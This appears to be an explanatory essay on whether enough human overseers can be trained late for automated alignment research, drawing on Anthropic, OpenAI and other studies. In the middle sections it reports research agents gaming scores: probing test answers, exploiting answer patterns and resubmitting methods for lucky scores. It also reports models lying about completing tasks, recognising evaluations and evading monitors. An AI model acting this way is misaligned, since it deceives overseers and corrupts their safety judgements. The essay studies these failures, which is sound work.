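# The just-in-time overseer assumption in plans to automate alignment research

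## What the assumption is and what a reader needs to know first

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including when nobody can check them. Much of it is experimental. Researchers give a model a hidden flaw and see whether colleagues can find it, examine a model's internal activity for signs of deception, or test whether a fix that works on a small model still works on a large one. Since at least 2022, AI companies and independent writers have proposed that AI systems do most of this work, mainly because they would be faster. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls humans "slow, and scarce". AI already speeds up the development of more capable AI, and if safety work still moves at human speed, it may fall too far behind to be useful.

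In automated alignment research, AI agents do a large and growing share of the work. A research agent is an AI system that carries out research tasks such as designing, running and writing up experiments. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates empirical research, which is running experiments towards a given aim, from conceptual research, which is working out what the aim should be and how to measure it. (The third type is direct work on a particular system, such as auditing its training data.) Present agents are best suited to experiments. Cotton-Barratt thinks choosing what to measure is often the hardest part of empirical work, and it is also harder to automate because no verifiable signal shows whether anyone has made progress.

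That leaves work for people, at least for a while. An overseer is a person who directs research agents, judges their results, or decides whether the evidence justifies trusting a system.

### An overseer at work

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment that gives a fair picture of the job. The team set up nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace, and gave them a shared forum, a place to store code and a server that scored their ideas. The agents had to get a strong model to learn well from a much weaker teacher, which stands in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant that the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 meant that it performed as well as it could. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of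 combined work, for about $18,000.

People did fairly little in those 800 hours, but most of what they did mattered. They chose the problem and the scoring. They gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, because agents without one soon converged on similar ideas. They otherwise left the agents alone, since prescribing a workflow made the results worse. Then they inspected the entries and found cheating. One agent had noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Another ran pieces of code against tests and read off the answers it was supposed to predict. The team disqualified these entries, which would have counted as successes on scores alone. The team also tested the best method that didn't involve cheating in other settings. It scored 0.94 on new maths tasks and 0.47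 on coding, and brought no statistically significant improvement to a production model.

Anthropic had picked a problem with a single objective score, and acknowledged that most alignment problems are less neat. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a later and larger study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, also used measurable targets. Five agents at a time worked on one fault, such as deception or sycophancy, for up to 48 hours. They produced far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them, so each agent had to write a short paper on its method before seeing any result, and a separate AI monitor compared the paper with the code. An overseer in this arrangement mostly reads documents, supported by automatic checks.

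Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents did better when people suggested research directions. They started 30 runs from the ideas of experienced safety researchers and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. For faults that public benchmarks already measure, the overseer may therefore no longer need to suggest directions. Chen and colleagues still propose that people choose or build the benchmarks and refine the methods that agents find.

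### The alignment MVP and hand-off

Plans of this kind often include two milestones that are easy to confuse. The first is the alignment MVP, a term Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, adapted from the software business, where a "minimum viable product" is the simplest version of a product that is already useful. Carlsmith uses the term for an AI that safely does alignment research at the level of top human experts or above. This milestone is appealing because people would not need a full solution to making a superintelligence safe, only an AI that can help them find one. Carlsmith argues that building such an AI is at least no harder than finding the solution themselves.

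Hand-off is the point after which people no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research. An alignment MVP does not by itself bring about hand-off, because an AI might match the best experts while the safety of its work still depends in part on people evaluating it. Carlsmith thinks this could in principle stay true of AIs well beyond human level. Human evaluation also doesn't have to delay the research, since the agents could keep working while overseers read the work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem.

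Between the first capable research agents and hand-off there is therefore a stretch, of unknown length, in which the work needs overseers.

### The five premises

The just-in-time overseer assumption is that organisations can train enough competent overseers quickly once capable research agents exist, so that nobody has to train them long before. The name comes from manufacturing, where a factory has parts delivered just as the assembly line needs them. Hardly anyone states the assumption outright. Spelled out, it has five premises, the last of which is really a conclusion from the others:

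1. Human judgement stays necessary for some period after capable research agents arrive.
2. That period needs more qualified people than exist.
3. Newcomers can learn the skill quickly, with AI help.
4. There will be time to teach them, and institutions able to do it.
5. So training can wait.

The case for the first premise starts from how people would come to trust automated research. *Automation collapse* argues that if empirical testing validates the research, people will still have to do about as much safety assurance as if humans had written the methods. The need for human judgement doesn't guarantee that people will provide it. The post *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that handing research to AI of nearly human level might seem fine at first and make people complacent, when they are already not very good at catching errors in what models produce.

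There is a rough count for the second premise. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* puts the number of full-time researchers thinking seriously about catastrophic AI risk at about 100 when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, the first model in its GPT series, and at about 600 by 2025. That is a small field, but whether it is too small depends on how much oversight the research will need. The count also doesn't show how many of these researchers could do an overseer's job.

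Premises 3 and 4 carry most of the weight, and neither means much without the other. Training time is the time a newcomer needs to become an overseer whose judgement others can rely on. Call it *T*. Let *R* be the time it takes to find recruits and set up the teaching, and *W* the time from the arrival of capable research agents to the first important decision for which the existing overseers are too few. Late training meets that decision only if

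*R* + *T* ≤ *W*.

A two-year apprenticeship is short enough if *W* is ten years, but too long if *W* is one. AI help might well shorten *T*, but better AI could also shorten *W* by bringing the hard decisions forward, so fast progress does not automatically favour late training.

Waiting may still be unwise even when the inequality holds. The closest thing to a direct reply is Steven Byrnes's *"Endgame Safety" for AGI* (2023), which argues against the broader idea of saving effort for the last stretch before artificial general intelligence. Byrnes grants that researchers will know more by then about the systems they face. But they will also be short of time, and nobody can quickly hire an unlimited number of people without taking on some who know less or need lengthy training. Teaching people now enlarges the pool that employers can hire from later. This argument relies on general experience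 of hiring rather than measured training times, and Byrnes did not consider whether AI tutors might shorten the training.

An argument for starting later is that skills can go out of date. Someone who spent years learning to propose fixes for sycophancy would have learned a task that agents can now do without guidance, judging by Chen and colleagues' results. Someone who starts later can at least practise on the agents that need overseeing. The strength of this argument depends on how much of an overseer's skill is general scientific judgement, which goes out of date slowly, and how much is familiarity with particular tools.

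### Three claims that resemble it

OpenAI's early plan relied on the belief that checking research is easier than producing it. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) calls checking "substantially easier", especially with AI assistance, and so expects human researchers to spend more and more of their time reviewing. This compares the two tasks for someone who is already qualified, and doesn't address how long it takes to become qualified. A mathematician can often check a proof in a fraction of the time it took to find, but has first spent a decade learning mathematics. In Carlsmith's more extreme example, a large team of untrained online workers would probably fail to evaluate new research in string theory, even if AI broke the job into small pieces for them. So premise 3 could be false even if checking is much easier than producing.

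Another claim is that a handful of expert overseers is enough. If so, premise 2 fails and the assumption is unnecessary, because there is no shortage of overseers for late training to fill. Overseers who intervene only when something looks wrong might each cover a great deal of research. But output may grow faster than people can read it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* forecasts that the company's staff will stop writing code and only review it, and that human review will become the bottleneck if it cannot keep pace with what Claude produces.

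Some also expect that people will soon not be needed at all. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark sees a chance of more than 60% that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. That forecast is about what AI will be able to do, and people might still be needed to judge whether the successor can be trusted to be safe. AI may take over that judging too. Anthropic looked at 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. Its best model of April 2026 made the better suggestion 64% of the time, against 51% for the best model of the previous November. Another copy of Claude marked the answers, and the sample consisted entirely of human missteps, so the result falls well short of showing that the models have better judgement overall. But if the trend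 continues, premise 1 could hold for only a short time, which would also leave little time to train the people needed.

### Reading a plan that does not mention training

Most plans for automated alignment research do not cover where overseers will come from. This omission is consistent with at least three beliefs. The author may think that present staff suffice, which means rejecting premise 2. The author may expect to train new people late, once the agents exist and the need is clear. Or the author may think hand-off will come before any shortage appears. Only the belief in late training is the just-in-time overseer assumption, so it would be unfair to attribute it to every author who leaves the subject out.

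It matters which belief a plan rests on, because different facts would undermine each. Whether present staff suffice depends on how many hours of checking the research requires. Late training depends on how long people take to become competent, and early hand-off depends on whether anyone could justify giving up human checks so soon. Sometimes a plan contains clues, such as a hiring target or a date by which AI is to take over. Often it has none, and a reader can't tell which belief it rests on. Carlsmith counts staff and expert feedback among the scarce resources, and worries that talk of passing the problem to AIs will hide how much work people still have to do.

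A reader can make the assumption explicit by asking what work a plan leaves to people, how many people that work takes, what skill they need, by when they are needed, and how the plan supplies them. The chapters on particular plans cover these five questions for each plan. A promise to keep "human oversight" answers none of them, since the phrase could describe one executive signing a form or several hundred scientists rerunning experiments.

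The answers can also change as a programme goes on. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sketches an early stage at which agents run fairly open-ended research while people set the targets and put together the overall safety assessment, a judgement, drawn from all the evidence, of how likely the next AI system is to be safe. At a later stage the agents invent research methods and increasingly write the assessments themselves, in concepts less and less familiar to human readers. People then steer, allocate resources and evaluate the results, much as a funding body does with its grants. The sketch supports an argument about undetected errors, so it does not cover head counts, dates or recruitment. It does suggest that an overseer trained for the early stage, who can tell whether an experiment's result will carry over to other settings, might need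 to learn a good deal more to judge an assessment that agents wrote.

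## What human overseers of automated alignment research have to judge

Overseers have to choose research directions, check individual results, judge whether a measurement reflects the property that matters, combine the results into an overall safety assessment, and decide when to stop. Some of these tasks are much harder than others, mostly because it is hard for anyone to tell a good answer from a bad one.

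Bowkis and colleagues, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, place tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree about the answer. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. It is difficult to specify exactly what makes something a photograph of a bus, but almost anyone can see whether a photograph has been labelled correctly. The worrying cases are hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers is of limited help on these tasks, because they tend to err in the same direction. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, although they had no good evidence for it.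 It took the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 to change their minds.

Work that looks easy to check often depends on judgement calls. An agent that searches for ways to make a model misbehave must decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to put the model in, how to interpret the transcripts and what to report. An overseer who checks only that the code runs correctly leaves those decisions to the agent.

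### Ways of evaluating research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it, not by how hard it was to produce. Relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it counts as normal science under his scheme because physicists could check it against mathematics and observation.

The easiest research to evaluate is what Carlsmith calls "number go up", where people mainly check whether a metric improved. Much research on making AI more capable works this way, as do efforts to lower a model's rate of sycophancy. An overseer of such work must know enough statistics to tell an improvement from noise, and understand the scoring well enough to see how an agent could improve the number without solving the problem.

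Normal science involves looser questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and what else could explain its result. Answering them takes an experimentalist's training. People have a fairly strong record in normal science, which Carlsmith attributes to constant contact with new data and, in some fields, to mathematical checks. Progress is harder where experiments are hard to run, as in neuroscience or economics.

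People can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it. Philosophy is the standard example. In alignment, it includes describing threats that nobody can yet test for and drawing up an overall strategy. The overseer has to find unstated premises, think of objections and decide how confident to be in the conclusions. It is also hard to find out which overseers are good at this, because their judgments can't be checked against a known answer in time.

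Carlsmith also separates judging an output from judging the process that produced it. A reader can check a string theory textbook's accuracy by working through its claims, or by looking at the authors' reputations and the peer review. Most real evaluation combines the two. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story, so the same story would be very weak evidence if Bob were superintelligent.

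People who review a colleague's paper usually have good reason to think that the colleague was trying to do sound research. They may not have that reason with an agent, so an equally careful reading of its paper justifies less confidence. An overseer needs to know the subject to judge outputs. Judging the process requires knowledge of the agents that an excellent experimentalist might have little of: how training shaped them, what their internal activity reveals, and whether good work on tasks that people can check predicts good work on tasks that people can't.

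### Choosing directions

Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research as one of the fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Steering requires judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough.

Human taste in picking individual directions may matter less than researchers think. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), the technical account of the nine-agent experiment described earlier, ask whether good research needs taste or merely variety, since an elegant idea can do worse in practice than a plain one. Jan Leike, by then at Anthropic, similarly suggests in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that agents could try many things that a person with better taste would skip, then filter the findings and replicate the most interesting ones. He adds that decisions based on taste take up a very small fraction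 of the time his team spends on alignment research. But those decisions can determine whether the rest of the time is well spent, and the filtering works only if somebody can recognise a good finding.

A narrow search for methods is easier to overlook. When Chen and colleagues set agents to work on sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Scores kept rising, so an overseer could not have told from the leaderboard that the agents were neglecting other approaches. In two further runs, one on power seeking and one on sycophancy, the team accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as sufficiently novel. In behavioural tests, the resulting method was much better than the usual one for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. Two runs are thin evidence about the value of novelty, but the power-seeking result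 shows that agents can miss better methods by staying close to the literature. An overseer needs broad enough knowledge of the field to see what the agents have not tried.

### Checking a single result

According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), AI systems often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures showing that, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed such tasks in 29% of samples. An overseer therefore can't accept an agent's summary of its own work without checking it.

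In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, agents cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They changed their answer to one test question at a time and watched the score to learn which answer was right. They also trained models from many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found other ways to cheat. The standard safeguard is to test a method on unfamiliar data, but some methods that exploited accidental patterns in the maths and coding questions also did well on the unfamiliar questions. To reject these methods, a reviewer had to understand why they worked.

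People can still judge the agents' work. Wen and colleagues found the agents' methods understandable and could verify them in far less time than it would have taken to devise them. Automatic monitors also do much of the reading. Chen and colleagues used one to search the records of 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In two-thirds of those cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The overseer still has to judge whether the monitor missed other cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of it, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

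### Judging what a measurement reflects

Researchers can't give a powerful AI a chance to do serious harm just to see what it does. Instead, they measure a proxy, such as performance on honesty tests or signals from the model's internal activity, and judge how much it reveals about behaviour they can't safely observe. Bowkis and colleagues think this makes alignment research fuzzier than capabilities research, where researchers can usually measure what they want to improve.

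Chen and colleagues chose faults that have public benchmarks, so that an objective score rather than fallible human opinion would determine whether a fix worked. This removes one judgement from the research process, but somebody still has to decide whether the benchmarks are any good. The team used three to five for each fault, reasoning that a method could improve all of them only by actually changing the model's behaviour. In a separate trial, optimising on a single benchmark produced no result that generalised. The team also acknowledges that its evaluations are only proxies for how models behave in use. Anthropic adds that some failures are too rare or too recent for anyone to have built a benchmark, and that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. An overseer has to identify omissions like these without help from a score.

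For production models, Leike considers automated auditing the best measure so far, "albeit very imperfect". Researchers give one AI a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the model can prevent only by harming people, and that AI tries to get the model to misbehave. A second AI grades the model's behaviour. Anthropic's models improved greatly on this measure during 2025, but a model might do well because it recognises a test. The company found and removed a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being evaluated. The final model was less aware of tests and also behaved better. From this and other evidence, including users' impressions, Leike concludes that awareness of tests accounts for little of the improvement.

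Whether or not that conclusion is right, the reasoning behind it shows the skill involved. Someone had to imagine how the score could fail to reflect the property, then find evidence that would distinguish the two explanations. Being able to read the transcripts helped. Once people no longer understand what models do, Leike expects the work to feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at". Wen and colleagues already see the bottleneck in alignment research moving from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

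### Combining results into a safety assessment

In the programme that Bowkis and colleagues describe, the overall safety assessment estimates the probability that the next AI is not scheming, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If that AI will also do alignment research, the assessment must estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the system after it. Each assessment therefore depends on the one before it, and an early error can undermine all the later ones.

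An assessment can be badly wrong even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

Suppose an overseer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming. Ten studies then test the model, and it passes all of them. A safe model is certain to pass each study, while a scheming model has a one-in-three chance of passing each.

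If the studies are independent, a scheming model would pass all ten with a probability of (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is scheming is now

0.2 × (1/3)¹⁰ ÷ [0.2 × (1/3)¹⁰ + 0.8] ≈ 0.000004,

or about 4 in a million.

Now suppose that all ten studies assume that the model can't tell when it is in a test, and that there is a 10% chance that this is wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming model passes everything. Its chance of passing all ten studies is then 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰, which is almost exactly 0.1, and the calculation becomes

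0.2 × 0.1 ÷ [0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8] ≈ 0.024,

or about 2.4%. That is nearly 6,000 times the earlier figure, from the same ten results.

An overseer could check each study line by line and find nothing wrong. More studies of the same kind would not help, because the probability that the model is scheming stays at about 2.4% however many it passes. One extra study that did not depend on the assumption the others share, and that a scheming model would pass one time in three, would lower the probability to 0.8%. The overseer therefore has to recognize the shared assumption, know what sort of study could do without it, and estimate well how likely the assumption is to fail. If the chance of failure were 1% instead of 10%, the probability of scheming would be about 0.25%, and if it were 30%, about 7%.

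In real evidence, some links between papers are obvious, such as a shared technique for reading a model's internal activity, but others are hidden. A group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated as a pair. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once. An overseer could have an agent pick out a few key papers, but would then have to trust the agent's choice. Specialists in safety cases have proposed mapping the links with Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another, but these can include only the dependencies that somebody has thought of.

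Carlsmith accepts that this task is at least partly conceptual, even when all the underlying evidence comes from experiments.

### Deciding to stop

Once an assessment yields a probability, someone has to decide what to do about it. A company willing to accept a risk of one in a thousand would go ahead on the first calculation above and stop on the second. The decision requires judging how much risk is tolerable and how bad a delay would be, which are not scientific questions.

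The evidence will also probably be incomplete when the decision is due. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk, as used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because each new level of AI capability brings its own complexity. Work could also be stopped at more than one point. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release, and a model that is safe enough for one stage may not be safe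 enough for the next.

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its model development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives as background that the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that preliminary evidence suggested a forthcoming model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Neither was a finished assessment. Whoever decides to slow development has to recognise that partial evidence is already bad enough, while development continues for as long as they wait for better evidence.

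Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between a programme whose overseers know it has found no way to align the next AI and one whose overseers wrongly believe it has succeeded. Stopping is easier in the first case, because only a visible failure gives people a reason to halt.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues expect safety assessments to contain hidden errors whether humans or AIs write them, but they give five reasons why errors could be harder to find in research done by AIs.

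Developers train agents partly on human approval. This optimisation pressure discourages the mistakes that reviewers notice but leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make alien mistakes, which reviewers don't think to look for because no human colleague would make them. Some of these are easy to fix once someone notices them. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

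Errors in AI research are also likely to be more correlated, because agents that share weights, data and training tend to make the same mistakes, whereas separate groups of people are more likely to make different ones. A reader who replied to Leike's post argued that human science is trustworthy because such groups catch each other's mistakes, and that relying on one model, or a few closely related ones, would remove this protection. A larger volume of research is also harder to judge, because it has more room for hidden links between studies and reviewers who have to hurry miss more. Finally, some solutions may depend on arguments that people can't follow at all, however carefully they read.

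These reasons are plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues offer no measurements comparing the rates of undetected error in human and AI alignment research. The cheating described above shows that agents do things their overseers fail to anticipate. It is still a prediction that agents will produce arguments people can't follow, although Wen and colleagues also expect this if developers reward agents only for results.

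In most sciences, later work would expose the errors, but in alignment an overoptimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues mention choosing and training human judges more carefully as a possible remedy, but doubt that it would be enough, because human judgement is limited. If they are right, even a well-trained overseer would fail at some of these tasks.

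Carlsmith's essay, published a year earlier, gives reasons to be more hopeful. Much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people evaluate fairly well. It also has advantages over biology or physics, because researchers can inspect and alter their subjects freely and run experiments at the speed of a computer. At first, overseers only have to judge research at the level of the best human experts, not the work of a superintelligence. Agents that are good at experiments could also help people get better at evaluating arguments. For example, they might plant subtle errors in philosophical papers and test which kinds of assistance help readers find them.

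This is a good answer for single experiments but a weaker one for the assessment as a whole, and Carlsmith points out some of its limits. People already disagree about which human alignment research is good. Scientists built their track record in fields where they rarely had to guard against sabotage, and a review that catches honest mistakes may miss a deliberately hidden bug. Mistakes can also do far more harm than in capabilities research, where a team whose training run fails can usually try again.

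On both accounts, the greatest difficulty therefore lies largely in judgements that no experiment can settle in time. They differ over how much of the work consists of such judgements. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can reach an alignment MVP mainly through experiments, without major conceptual advances. Bowkis and colleagues think that the experiments also require fuzzy judgements throughout. If they are right, there may be no large, easily checked part of the research that overseers can safely leave to less skilled reviewers.

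### From researcher to funder

The overseers' work also changes as automation proceeds. In the early stage that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, people still make most of the judgements that safety depends on. They decide whether a result will hold outside the experiment, whether a better score reflects a better model, whether the experiments cover enough situations, and whether the evidence is sufficient. They might even combine the evidence informally, by surveying research staff. An experienced alignment researcher has made most of these judgements before, so Carlsmith's comparison with ordinary science fits well at this stage.

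In the late stage, agents make many of those judgements and also invent the metrics, which leaves people in much the same position as a funding body. People devised the score that Anthropic's nine agents worked to raise, so people could at least ask what it left out. If an agent devises the score and other agents optimise it, any flaw in the score affects all the research that relies on it.

Funders manage without being able to do the research themselves, but they rely heavily on applicants' track records and the opinions of independent experts. An agent's track record would come mostly from work that people were able to check, and the best-informed reviewers might be other copies of the same model. A late-stage overseer would therefore have to rely much more than funders do on evidence about the process, above all on whether agents that did good work where people could check it will do equally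 good work where they can't.

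## What AI companies' plans require of human overseers

OpenAI set out an early company plan for automated alignment research in August 2022. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, who wrote it, wanted models to take over almost all the thinking in alignment research. OpenAI had already used about 20,000 hours of human feedback to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Reviewing research, which the plan leaves to people, takes much more expertise than rating a model's answers.

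The authors thought research was easier to review than to produce, but they also gave finding every flaw in a scientific paper as an example of a task people would struggle with. Reviewing a paper can be easier than writing one and still be too hard to do reliably. The authors expected AI assistance to help, and in one of their experiments a model's critical comments helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries. But they warned that relying on an AI assistant could amplify its biases.

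The authors answered only one of the five questions, the one about what people would do. They did not say how many reviewers would be needed, what skill they would need, or when. On supply, they made only a general appeal for research engineers and scientists, and they did not mention teaching anyone to review. They probably believed that existing staff and ordinary hiring would suffice, since they described researchers moving from producing research to reviewing it, but they never discussed whether there would be enough reviewers.

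### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, with the goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The team would get 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured so far. It planned to reach the goal by building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which it would need well before the deadline. In Filan's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike worked backwards from mid-2027. He said the team should know by mid-2025 which techniques could align the automated researcher. By mid-2026 it should have mostly finished building it, if models were capable enough by then.

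Leike wanted AI to do 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks. If people still do a fraction *h* of the work and are the bottleneck, output can grow by a factor of at most 1/*h*. That is 10 if AI does 90% of the work, 100 at 99% and 1,000 at 99.9%. A company could hire more people for the remaining tasks, but Leike thought hiring scaled poorly compared with buying chips to run more AI.

Leike divided the tasks into two groups. One was engineering, such as implementing and running experiments, which he expected the wider field to automate anyway. The other included deciding which experiments would improve oversight and what to do after finishing a paper. He wanted his team to focus on automating these decisions because alignment was still "vague and confusing" and experts disagreed about the best directions.

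Filan asked whether the human team would still have jobs once the automated researchers were running. Leike said he would be excited to be replaced, but expected people to do whatever the AI could not. He also wanted some people to keep trying to understand what the AI was doing at a high level, even after the details were beyond them. He said those people might not be his current team, and the work might need "a very different skillset than we have right now". He did not describe those skills. His remark matters for the just-in-time assumption because a company can't rely on its present staff for a job that needs skills they lack.

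The team had about 20 people at the time. Leike expected perhaps 30 by the end of 2023 and thought the team was unlikely to exceed 100 within the four years. The growth would come from millions of virtual AI workers. With one million virtual workers and 100 people, each person would be responsible for 10,000. Leike accepted that nobody could look at all their work, and that people who tried to give detailed feedback on it would miss important bugs. He hoped to rely partly on scalable oversight, in which AI helps people evaluate work they could not evaluate well alone. People could also check a random sample, but the team would then need to know whether the AI behaved equally well on unchecked work. One of the team's groups had begun to study that problem.

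In another 2023 interview, Rob Wiblin's *Jan Leike on OpenAI’s massive push to make superintelligence safe*, Leike explained why he thought a small team could succeed. He thought research was easier to evaluate than to do, just as it is easier to pick a good smartphone than to build one, and a manager can tell whether employees are doing a good job without being able to do it. But he also said that a reader might not find all the flaws in a paper written by AI, that fraudulent research had sometimes gone undetected for decades, and that people are not very good at evaluating research unless they have a lot of time. He added that the AI might even steer its reviewers towards techniques that didn't work. If careful reviewing takes that much time, a small team can review only a small part of what a very large automated workforce produces.

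OpenAI sought recruits for the team among machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment. It argued that aligning superintelligence is fundamentally a machine learning problem and told these experts that this was the time to switch. The announcement did not mention training them. OpenAI seems to have believed that machine learning experience would carry over to alignment quickly, which resembles the third premise of the just-in-time assumption. But it was hiring about three years before it expected to have an automated researcher, so the recruits would have had time to learn on the job.

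The exception is the different skillset that Leike mentioned. If people could learn it only by working with the automated researcher, recruitment and training together (*R* + *T*) would have had to fit into about a year, from mid-2026 to mid-2027 (*W* in the earlier inequality). Leike did not make this calculation, but it follows from his schedule.

OpenAI also needed qualified people outside the company. A footnote to the announcement specified that a solution had to include evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community. Leike told Filan that the company needed independent auditors because people easily convince themselves of what they have an incentive to believe. He worried about a case where a model was probably safe, but a few experts were still unsure and every week of delay cost a fortune. After several weeks of inconclusive tests, the pressure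 to release it would be hard to resist. His remedy was to get much better at measuring alignment. Somebody outside the company would still have to understand the measurements well enough to reject them, and the announcement did not cover where such people would come from.

The plan never got a full trial, so nobody found out whether a hundred people would have been enough. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike moved to Anthropic to continue the same kind of work.

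### OpenAI's dates for an automated researcher

OpenAI's current goals date from October 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that by September 2026 the company would have an AI that could assist with research as an intern does, and that a more capable AI researcher would follow by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first goal. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The AI researcher is supposed to advance both deep learning and alignment, still under human supervision.

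People at OpenAI set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. These are most of the judgements that an overseer has to make. The company's usage data are consistent with this division of labour. High-level planning makes up very little of the text that its agents produce, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own.

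By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Agents had overtaken people on this measure only that summer. eWeek points out that the ratio measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It is also far below what Leike had in mind in 2023, when he envisaged agents doing 99% of the work. That would be a ratio of 99 to 1 if a day of agent effort counted the same as a human day. At 3.1 to 1, agents account for about 76% of total effort. The comparison is crude, because Leike was counting tasks, but it suggests that each OpenAI researcher still supervises a small fraction of the work that the Superalignment plan would have required.

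OpenAI expects this to change as automation advances, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of researchers' time and becoming the main bottlenecks. In its account, the company does not say how it would relieve those bottlenecks if they turned out to be human judgement. It also does not mention recruiting or training people to oversee agents, or say how many such people it has.

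This omission fits best with a belief that present staff are enough. OpenAI's researchers already direct agents daily, often several at once, so the company may see no separate job to recruit for. A belief in early hand-off fits less well, because OpenAI describes an automated researcher that people supervise and admits that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. OpenAI could also be leaving training until later. If it trained additional overseers after its intern arrived and wanted them ready for the automated researcher, it would have about 18 months from September 2026.

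Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours to help colleagues fix failing experiments. Attendance has fallen during 2026 because agents are good at this, and one team has stopped holding sessions to work on other improvements. This frees experienced people for harder problems, but it may also give junior researchers fewer chances to watch an expert work out what went wrong. OpenAI does not report how the change has affected learning.

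### More work for the same people

OpenAI's newer safety measures create more work for people with good judgement. Its September 2026 guidelines for safety cases cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. The safeguards it described in November include alignment tests, close monitoring of models that staff use, incident response and disclosure. Software can do much of the monitoring, but someone has to decide whether a test result is reassuring and what caused an incident. These decisions will probably fall to many of the same people who review automated research.

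OpenAI has also brought in outsiders. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, independently evaluate the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors work on site in a secure environment, under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This partly provides the independent scrutiny that Leike wanted in 2023. It is limited as a source of overseers, because experts are unavailable for other work while they are at OpenAI.

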